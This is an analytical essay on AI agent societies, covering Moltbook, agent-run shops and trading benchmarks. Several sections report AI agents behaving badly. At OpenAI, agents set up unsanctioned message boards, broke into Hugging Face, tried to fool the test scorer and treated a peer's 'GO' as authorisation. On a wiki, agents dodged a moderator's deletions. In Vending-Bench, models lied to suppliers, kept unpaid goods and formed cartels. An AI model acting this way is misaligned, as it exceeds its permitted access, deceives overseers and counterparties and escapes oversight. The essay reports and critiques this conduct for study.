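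Word turnover has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues tracked phrases of one to five words and calculated what share of those in use each day were new and what share never appeared again. Both rates levelled off well above zero, so the agents did not settle on a fixed vocabulary. But people on a busy forum also keep producing new phrases, and Li and colleagues did not measure a human forum for comparison.

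Their tests of individual agents are more informative:

- **Change over time.** For agents with at least ten posts, they compared the first half of the posts with the second. Most agents changed only modestly, the most active changed least, and they were as likely to move away from the forum's centre as towards it.
- **Response to feedback.** They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. If the agent learned from votes, its next ten posts should have been more like the best three and less like the worst. On average there was no such movement, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.
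- **Response to other agents.** They compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on something with its 20 posts afterwards. Its later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on, and the result was about the same for random posts from the same day.
- **Lasting influence.** They ranked agents each day by how many comments they received, giving more weight to comments from agents that ranked highly themselves. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they were not the same agents from one day to the next. The agent with the most comments over the whole period received 4,462, or about 0.2% of the total.
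- **Shared knowledge.** The researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no reply at all. Only five of the others drew any reference to a user or post, and on only one did the references turn out to be valid.

Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". Their study is the best evidence so far on whether Moltbook passes the interaction test, because it includes comparisons with shuffled scores and random posts. It suggests that Moltbook mostly doesn't pass.

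The result is narrower than the phrase suggests, though. An agent needs at least 40 posts to have 20 on each side of a comment, and agents averaged seven or eight. The test therefore covers only very heavy posters, which probably include many spam accounts. The feedback test also had little feedback to work with. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 54% of posts received no upvotes. If ten posts in a row have a score of zero, the choice of the "best" three is arbitrary and there is nothing to learn from them.

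Measuring the meaning of posts could also miss small conventions. Agents in the naming game agreed on a letter, and a similar agreement on Moltbook, such as one on how to sign a post, would hardly affect these scores. And if commenting on a post influenced only the next thing an agent wrote, an average over 20 posts would mostly hide the effect.

### Studies that found more structure

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a larger dataset of 148,335 agents and just over a million posts up to 28 February. They claim that agents developed and enforced norms, and responded strongly to social rewards.

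To look for norms, they grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts and showed the ten most typical posts from each group to a language model, which judged whether the posts followed a clear pattern. In 130 submolts, at least one group did. But this method can't show that agents follow a pattern because others do. Posts in the same group resemble each other by design, and agents with the same model will write similar posts when they read the same description of a submolt.

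There is also some evidence of enforcement. On 9 February agents published 356,389 formulaic messages, 96% of that day's posts, for mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens on Moltbook. Agents in other submolts objected, and one complained of "zero actual conversations". Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the mbc-20 messages in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and classified 305 as complaints. These agents were evidently reacting to what others had posted, so this is an interaction effect, but a small one, at about 0.03% of all posts. Some owners who were tired of the spam may also have asked their agents to complain.

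Feng and colleagues compared posts by 9,214 agents with the agents' profile descriptions, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of agents. They take this as a sign that upvotes led agents to abandon their personas, which directly contradicts Li and colleagues.

There are at least three reasons for doubt. First, the study also found that agents generally drifted from their descriptions over their first week, so posts after almost any date would match the descriptions less closely than posts before it. A fair test would repeat the calculation using a random post instead of the most popular one, much as Li and colleagues shuffled the scores. Second, the token flood could have caused some of the drift, because an agent that turned to minting tokens would have stopped writing about the subjects in its profile. Li and colleagues'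 data ended the day before the flood, and they had removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times. Third, when Feng and colleagues randomly matched descriptions with other agents' posts and comments, the median similarity was 0.49. This is higher than both averages, so it is doubtful that the agents had much of a persona to drift from.

Other studies disagree about whether agents follow peers with good reputations. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that a small minority of agents had most of the followers, and that followers went to agents with high karma, the site's running total of approval. It interprets this as agents preferring peers with a good record. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001 between karma and followers. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts, so its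 score can hardly reflect a long record of useful contributions.

Researchers also disagree about communities. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues' summary, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents formed themed communities without human intervention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. They could both be right if agents gave their communities distinctive names and then posted whatever they liked in them, since one agent can open a community with a single request, but many agents have to cooperate to keep it on topic.

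### How much the instructions explain

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to 9 March, and found little that resembled conversation. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4% of threads, the agent that started the thread never returned to comment. The median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds. Only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, meaning that each had responded to the other. The researchers compare this with 22% on Twitter, but that figure is for people who follow each other, which takes much less effort than replying.

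They also offer an explanation, based on how agents responded to six changes they found in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. Strict limits, such as a maximum posting rate, had an immediate effect. General advice, such as to upvote good posts or stay on topic, had no effect until the staff added it to the checklist that agents follow at each check-in. A redesign of the checklist on 1 March halved the number of posts per day.

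This is probably the clearest evidence of cause and effect from Moltbook, although it was not a controlled experiment and other things were changing on the site at the same time. The cause was the site's staff, who edited a text file, and an ordinary forum can't double or halve its members' activity that way.

The checklist also makes the lack of conversation harder to interpret. Agents may have ignored replies because nothing on the checklist told them to look for any, so the figures don't show that agents are incapable of sustained discussion. Adding a step for answering replies would probably produce more mutual links and longer threads, but these would be largely due to whoever wrote the step.

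Moltbook offers even less evidence of accumulation. Alexander noticed that agents were exchanging tips and workflows, which is how a cumulative culture might begin, but wondered why one copy of Claude would know a trick that another didn't. An agent could have learned it from its owner's projects. But most threads ended after a single layer of comments, so there were few threads where agents could have improved on each other's tips.

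Ning Li claims to have measured how long influence lasts in a thread, and reports that AI dialogue has an "intrinsic forgetting mechanism". But the main evidence is the length of the messages. In threads by human-influenced agents, posts averaged 119 words, replies 65 and replies to replies 16. People's replies also tend to get shorter, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the agents forgot the subject.

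### From Meta's purchase to the present

In February Altman said that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed price and moved the forum's team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI research division. A Meta spokesperson said this would create new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. Shortly before the purchase, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that he didn't find Moltbook particularly interesting and was more amused by the people sneaking onto it.

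By then the site had tried to keep those people out. In February it introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve quickly and a person can't. This stops people from typing posts directly into the site, but they can still tell an agent what to post, or have an AI solve the puzzle and submit their own text with the answer.

By 6 June Moltbook claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7%, had an owner who had verified them. Verification shows that a person has claimed the agent, but not that the agent chooses what to write. Both numbers include agents that stopped posting long ago. Of the 53,809 agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues saw act at least five times, 92.7% did nothing in the last two days of the study, which leaves about 3,900 still active. Those two days were long enough for an agent on the default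 schedule to check in 96 times.

The forum was still running in late summer. Some of its recent posts come from simple scripted bots that don't use a language model. In July, for example, one of these bots posted that it appreciated gaming but liked anime on weekends.

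## Message boards that agents set up without permission

In 2026 agents at OpenAI began leaving each other messages in places where the company had not meant them to communicate. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, which posted because they were instructed to, these agents had no instructions to post. Many had impossible tasks, which gave them a practical reason to cooperate.

The best evidence comes from a group of agents that formed in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the group on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be beaten that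 way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but they all used the same store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 used the store to post a request for help.

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, and tried to mislead the program that scored their work.

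Much of this effort was unnecessary. The agents soon worked out the secret codes by other means and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained the codes.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task arrived. It had a much larger computing budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent became a leading coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Before acting, it wrote in its reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything."

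The successor sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing the break-in. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample is so small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Even on the successor's busiest day, most assignments came from other agents, so the group did not depend on a single leader.

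Some agents specialised. During the break-in, coordinators assigned others to separate "lanes", and the successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments. New arrivals often joined an existing project without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task.

### Rules and conflicts

The agents developed rules for using shared files and tools. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up what an earlier agent had done in a similar situation and announced a countdown. When no one posted a veto, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

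Agents could also restrain one another with vetoes. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents applied their ethical standards selectively, since at the time they were using computing resources that they had broken into.

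The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, which let others check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

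It is hard to tell which of these customs the agents learned from each other, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it, and about five hours later another agent apparently invented mailboxes independently. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at someone else's mailbox and decided to adopt "this new convention". By 13 July about 19,500 messages used mailboxes. Mailboxes spread at least partly by learning, and they are better evidence of a learned convention than anything on Moltbook.

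### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could ruin the test of the agent that ran them. In an early case, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, announced the experiment and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A apparently gave in. After others urged a third agent to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," although it still had a very large budget.

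The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Agents that had already seen the secret code called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they thought they had little to lose by giving up the test. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its own work, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

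Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the break-in during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help others, although the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. But the investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing, and agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The agents clearly cooperated, but the evidence for self-sacrifice is weaker.

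### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity on the second visit, but on the third they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

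These records let them establish authorship far better than anyone has on Moltbook. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one, and found a likely author for nearly all the rest. People wrote the original tasks, but agents wrote the messages and gave each other the assignments.

The meaning of the messages is less certain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These analyst agents produced over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in one early draft, and in another case invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators worry that this made the coordination look more impressive than it was, and they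 could not rule out that the analyst agents had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators report that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, but they admit that they chose some of their wording partly to encourage other companies to allow such investigations. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the arrangement to an aircraft manufacturer setting the limits of its own crash investigation, according to mitú's *Did AI Agents Really Form a ‘Civilization’?*. The comparison is fair when judging who was to blame, but it matters less for whether the agents had rules and coordinators, because OpenAI had little reason to invent those.

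### Whether working together helped

The group passes the test for an interaction effect. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it can't learn from what the scorer does next. On the board, an agent could arrange for others to receive information about the scorer after its own run had ended, which would have been no use to an agent working alone. Agents also influenced what others were willing to do. One recognised that the break-in was outside its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined in.

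Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents, as a group, reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the group never found the general way of fooling the scorer that it was looking for. Wijk and colleagues also caution that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In one project, a dozen or more agents offered to help a single volunteer, and the project produced a small piece of information about how the scorer started.

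The group's mistake about the scorer is also relevant to Henrich's theory, in which skill accumulates because learners copy whoever is most successful. Agents could test each other's tools but not see each other's scores, so if one submitted its code and passed, the others could not find out and copy it. A thousand agents could therefore keep improving their tools for days without discovering that the tools were unnecessary.

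The thousands of agents that never found the board are not a fair control group, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help.

### What later agents inherited

The board provides some evidence of accumulation. One of the tools for misleading the scorer spread on 9 July, and at least 30 agents had used some version of it by the end of the day. At least three agents seem to have built something similar earlier, but their versions did not spread, perhaps because those agents had not published easy instructions. Two days after the tool spread, another agent announced a version without the original's main limitation, and other agents then improved that version.

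This is closer to cumulative culture than the long chains of artifacts in TerraLingua, because the later tools could do things that the earlier ones could not. But the investigators did not test whether the later inventors needed the earlier work. On 11 July, two agents produced different solutions to the same problem at nearly the same time, so a capable agent might have found a solution without the archive.

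A later group of agents found the board after 13 July. Mitú reports that they ran on a newer model, continued the first group's work and eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues confirm only that later agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. They did not investigate further because these events fell outside the period they studied. Their copy of the board runs to 19 July. Subtracting their figures for the first group from the totals in that copy leaves about 390 later messages of a recognisable type, nearly 700 files and some 6,600 entries that they could not classify. The later agents may therefore have used the board more for storing files than for discussion, or they may have written in ways that the classification missed.

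The signatures are the best evidence that a custom outlasted the agents that started it. They do not show that the later group's achievements depended on what it inherited, since a newer model might have achieved the same things without it.

### The German-language wiki

Another group of agents had gathered on DseWiki, a largely abandoned German-language programming wiki. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published an investigation of it on 4 September. According to the technology site tbreak, they found roughly 18,000 posts, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. The counts may cover different pages, since the agents had tried to edit several related wikis. OpenAI has confirmed the incident.

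According to Simon Willison's timeline, the agents began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator removed some of their posts on 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began creating backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had stopped the agents, and resumed only briefly at the start of July.

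Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the wiki as a place where agents traded answers to a timed test, and reports that volunteers soon found more such sites. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the agents also left instructions for whoever arrived next. They used 3,700 names but called themselves a "swarm" in only three posts, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. So agents can cooperate on a large scale while rarely describing themselves as a group.

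The evidence is thinner than for the July board. The investigators worked mainly from what the agents had left on public pages, and they acknowledge gaps in their account. They can show that agents answered each other and reacted to the moderator, but not how much this improved the agents' test results.

Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, partly because they had permission to use the web. If so, different groups of agents came up with message boards in different places, which makes a tendency in OpenAI's models a more likely explanation than a tradition that agents passed on.

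### Training and computing power

OpenAI had encouraged this tendency, at least partly by accident. Mitú reports that in May, during the training of the research model that powered about 95% of the July agents, some agents received tasks they couldn't complete without internet access. They started to contact each other, which improved their scores, so training reinforced the habit. A reader commenting on the computer scientist Cal Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* quotes OpenAI's report, which describes the model as trained for "persistence and multiagent collaboration".

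The July agents were therefore spontaneous only in a limited sense. Nobody told them to create a board, but training had given them a strong inclination to do so. The board could not have continued earlier ones in the same store, because OpenAI had replaced the store on 6 July and erased its messages. PHASEONE10841 did not know about another board that agents had started five hours before its own. The habit of creating boards remained in the model's weights, but the agents had to start their rules and projects again.

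This is also the closest any of these groups has come to capability feedback. If mitú's account is right, contact between agents during training changed the model, which did not happen in the simulated societies or on Moltbook. But the change made agents more inclined to seek each other out, which doesn't necessarily make them better at AI research. OpenAI's training process produced the change, and neither group designed a better way to train models. The July board did not change the model because the agents were taking a test rather than being trained.

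The July group clearly fails the test of self-support. OpenAI supplied the models' computing power, and the group shrank when its runs ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the last of the 11 most important coordinators of the break-in. The investigators suspect an outside process stopped them, but don't know what it was. Activity on the board had dropped considerably by the end of the next day. The agents had gained access to some outside computing power, which they used for research and the break-in, but they could not use it to restart each other.

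### The dispute over "civilization"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called these groups "agent civilizations". In a passage that Newport quotes, he describes three of them at OpenAI, each arising from the remains of the one before. That description fits the third group, which found the second group's board, much better than it fits the second, which had no messages from the first group left to find.

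Patel argues that he would readily call an alien species a civilization if it behaved like this, and that avoiding words such as "intention" and "collaboration" makes the agents harder to understand. He is right about the words, because the agents' activity makes little sense unless you say that they wanted to get past the scorer and believed it would check their records. But intentions and collaboration are not enough to make a group a civilization, since a football team has both. His comparison with aliens is weaker, because we would assume that aliens had developed their own institutions. These agents had learned about owners and vetoes from human writing, and had worked together for only five days.

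Newport objects that the reasoning a model writes down may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Like Ethan Mollick, he blames science fiction in the training data for dramatic remarks about AI. These are good reasons not to treat "OH MY GOD!", one agent's reaction to finding the board, as proof of excitement. They don't account for the agents' coordinated actions, which included restoring files, dropping a plan after a veto and carrying out assignments. Newport originally described such swarms as a way for one program to split up a long prompt, but corrected this on 1 September after reading the METR report more closely. The hundreds of agents had started separately, and he calls their habit of leaving each other messages the most unexpected part of the incident.

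Mitú quotes two other critics. Paulo Carvão, a research fellow at Harvard, argues that "civilization" implies an independent purpose, while agents pursue the goals that people assign to them. The July agents were indeed still trying to pass OpenAI's test. But nobody had assigned them the goal of helping each other, and a group can have a culture without choosing its ultimate purpose, as the staff of most companies do. Gary Marcus wrote that the agents "did not magically emerge spontaneously" and questioned whether the investigators had full access. The training history supports his first point. On the second, the investigators eventually saw nearly all the activity on the July board, but not the events before and after it.

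Pillay (2026) uses a more modest word, "culture", in *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous*. The word fits the mailboxes and signatures, though they lasted only days and OpenAI's training had created the conditions for them.

In an AI-assisted essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that a metaphor can start from a real similarity and then add details for which there is no evidence. For example, an agent that uses up the last of its budget to benefit others does something with the structure of a sacrifice, but the word also suggests loyalty and a fear of death. Rao thinks the agents clearly made their own plans and organised themselves to some extent, but that nobody has shown they invented an independent goal. He also rejects the view that this was just an ordinary security failure, because ordinary system flaws don't explain why the agents formed an organisation.

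Rao takes the agents' language more seriously than Newport does, because one agent's words can become part of another's prompt and change what it does. His best example comes from OpenAI's report. An agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm, but it treated another agent's "GO" post as authorisation and proceeded. This suggests that the post influenced the agent, but it might have gone ahead anyway. Rao proposes changing the words and keeping everything else as similar as possible to see whether the agents act differently. Wijk and colleagues could not have done this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

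## Whether agents can run an economy that pays for itself

The agents that gathered in OpenAI's package store gave each other hundreds of assignments without charging, which they could do because OpenAI was paying for their computing power. Agents without a sponsor would have to earn money. A group of agents can trade a great deal and still depend entirely on people, so trade alone doesn't show that agents are starting to earn their own money, although some people see it as a sign that they are.

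### The accounting test

When one agent pays another, the payment is income for one and an expense for the other. If you add up the accounts of the whole group, these payments cancel out, which leaves:

change in the group's money = receipts from outside − costs paid to outsiders

An agent economy's outside costs include computing power, electricity, hosting and payment fees. An agent that runs a shop also has to pay for stock, rent and wages. To support itself, the economy must earn at least enough from outside to cover these costs.

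Suppose ten agents start with $100 each. Every day, each agent buys $20 worth of services from the next one in a circle, pays $6 for computing and hosting, and earns $1 from a human customer.

| Per day | One agent | All ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Received from other agents | $20 | $200 |
| Paid to other agents | −$20 | −$200 |
| Received from human customers | $1 | $10 |
| Paid for computing and hosting | −$6 | −$60 |
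| Change | −$5 | −$50 |

All ten agents run out of money after 20 days, even though each takes in $21 a day and looks like a busy small business. By then they have sold each other $4,000 worth of services. Doubling this trade would not make their money last longer, and a 1% payment fee would make it run out slightly sooner.

Trade within the group can still help indirectly. If the agents specialise, they may need less computing power or make something customers like better. If specialising cut their outside costs to $30 a day and raised their outside sales to the same amount, they could continue indefinitely.

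Gifts, investments and deposits from an owner don't count as receipts, because they only delay when the money runs out. Unpaid help from people should count as a cost. So should stolen computing power, like that which the July agents used, because someone else is paying for it.

Humanity grows its own food and generates its own electricity, so it has no outside suppliers to pay and needs no outside customers. Agents that ran their own power stations and chip factories could also pay for themselves without selling anything to people. No group of agents is close to doing that, so for now they need to sell to people or to firms that people own.

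### How separate an agent economy can be

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a way to classify these markets. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another, and they describe such an economy along two axes:

- **Origin.** People can set up an agent economy intentionally, for example as a safe experiment, or one can emerge because many people start using agents.
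- **Permeability.** In a permeable economy, events inside can affect the human economy and the other way round. An impermeable one is sealed off.

Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people change course. One of their worries is a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents had their own currency, a crash among them might do less damage elsewhere. But Tomašev and colleagues also think a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. With no outside income, it would also fail the accounting test unless it could produce its own computing power.

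Most simulations are intentional and nearly impermeable, including the simulated towns where agents earned credits. Shops that researchers have handed to agents are intentional but permeable, since they sell real goods to people. Cryptocurrency tokens linked to agents are also permeable, and the markets for them mostly emerged without an overall plan. An emergent but impermeable economy is harder to find, although Tomašev and colleagues suggest that one could arise if agents and humans had practical difficulty paying each other.

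The axes leave out who owns the agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully permeable, emergent agent economy would in practice amount to agents taking part in the existing human economy. Their prediction could therefore come true without agents having an economy of their own.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

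Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It priced tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic. When an employee questioned this, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

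Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a second phase that went better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering. It also worked with a merchandise designer called Clothius and a chief executive called Seymour Cash, both new. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

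The chief executive agent probably contributed little to the improvement. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up the full price of a sale. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. They also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", which used computing power without generating sales.

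Clothius was more useful, perhaps because it had a clearly separate job. It made a profit on some tungsten cubes, but doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. On the whole, the second phase supports the idea that agents can gain from specialising, but not from having another copy of the same model supervise them. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts during the same period, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

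The profits also don't show that the shop could support itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether it deducted the cost of running the agents or of the time people spent stocking shelves. Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything, and people had to rescue it from bad deals. Most customers were the experimenters' colleagues. They had tried for months to trick Claudius, and Anthropic thinks the shop did better partly because they had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

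The system did worse with less friendly customers. Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test it in their newsroom, where an agent started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had already reported that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

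### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an agent called Luna. Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the merchandise, including books, candles and prints, and it interviewed and hired human staff.

After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs had to pay Anthropic about the same amount for the AI. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a larger loss a few weeks earlier, with Luna "down $62,000". One of the two figures may come from confusing the money left with the money gone.

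The rent makes the gap much larger. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. On etailment's figures, the shop took in about $4,000 a month, while the AI and the rent together cost about $11,500. Sales would have had to nearly triple to cover both, even with free stock and unpaid staff.

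Some of Luna's decisions made this worse. It charged $48 for a book regularly priced at $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its attendance policy and for months only gave warnings and extra training. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

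Luna can spend money, but Andon Labs owns the shop, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The company's software also alerts it when Luna disobeys instructions. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, expects AI to run entire companies. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told The New York Times that an AI boss with no humans wouldn't work, because Luna forgets things.

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and had an agent called Mona run it. In May, PYMNTS reported early success in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many of those days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. Many of the first customers may have come out of curiosity about the AI manager,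 in which case the early sales were a poor guide to later ones.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) describes one of the problems. In the summer, Mona noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering them and other fresh food. This eliminated the waste but left only a packaged chocolate ball to eat. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. Mona had solved the immediate problem at the expense of the business, and a newer model from OpenAI had not fixed this.

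### Profits in a simulated year

Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The score is the bank balance at the end.

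The highest score in September 2026 was $15,515, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the real cost of running some models for a simulated year. The last column is the final balance minus this cost and the initial $500, treating simulated dollars as real.

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
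| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

By this calculation, all three models easily cover the cost of their computing. The best score has also risen quickly, by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. That is about four times Astra's score, so the models still have plenty of room to improve.

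But the simulation provides the customers, and finding customers is the hardest part of the accounting test. It also leaves out most of the costs that Luna has to cover. The machine costs $730 a year, compared with $90,000 in rent for Andon Market, and there are no staff to pay. Luna's AI bill of about $4,000 a month is nearly 60 times Astra's average for a simulated month. A high score shows that a model can keep track of a small business for thousands of steps, but not that it could find enough real customers to cover its costs.

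Some of the gains also came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and all three models that Andon Labs tested in September lied to suppliers. Real suppliers might check these claims, stop delivering or go to court. Astra had the highest score and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a high score evidently did not require dishonesty.

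In the Arena version, agents run competing machines at the same location. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other, their average balances totaled $26,554, compared with $34,200 when each played alone. More agents don't bring in proportionally more customers, and competition can push prices down. Agents can fix prices to avoid this, and Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time.

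### Buyers that take the first offer

Vending-Bench simulates its customers, so it can't show what happens when agents also do the buying. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) tested this with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent looked for a product or service, such as a meal or a home repair, contacted businesses, compared their offers and paid with fictional money. The researchers knew what each customer wanted, so they could check how good its purchase was.

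The agents could find nearly the best deals when the search was easy, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models were strongly biased towards the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than offering better quality.

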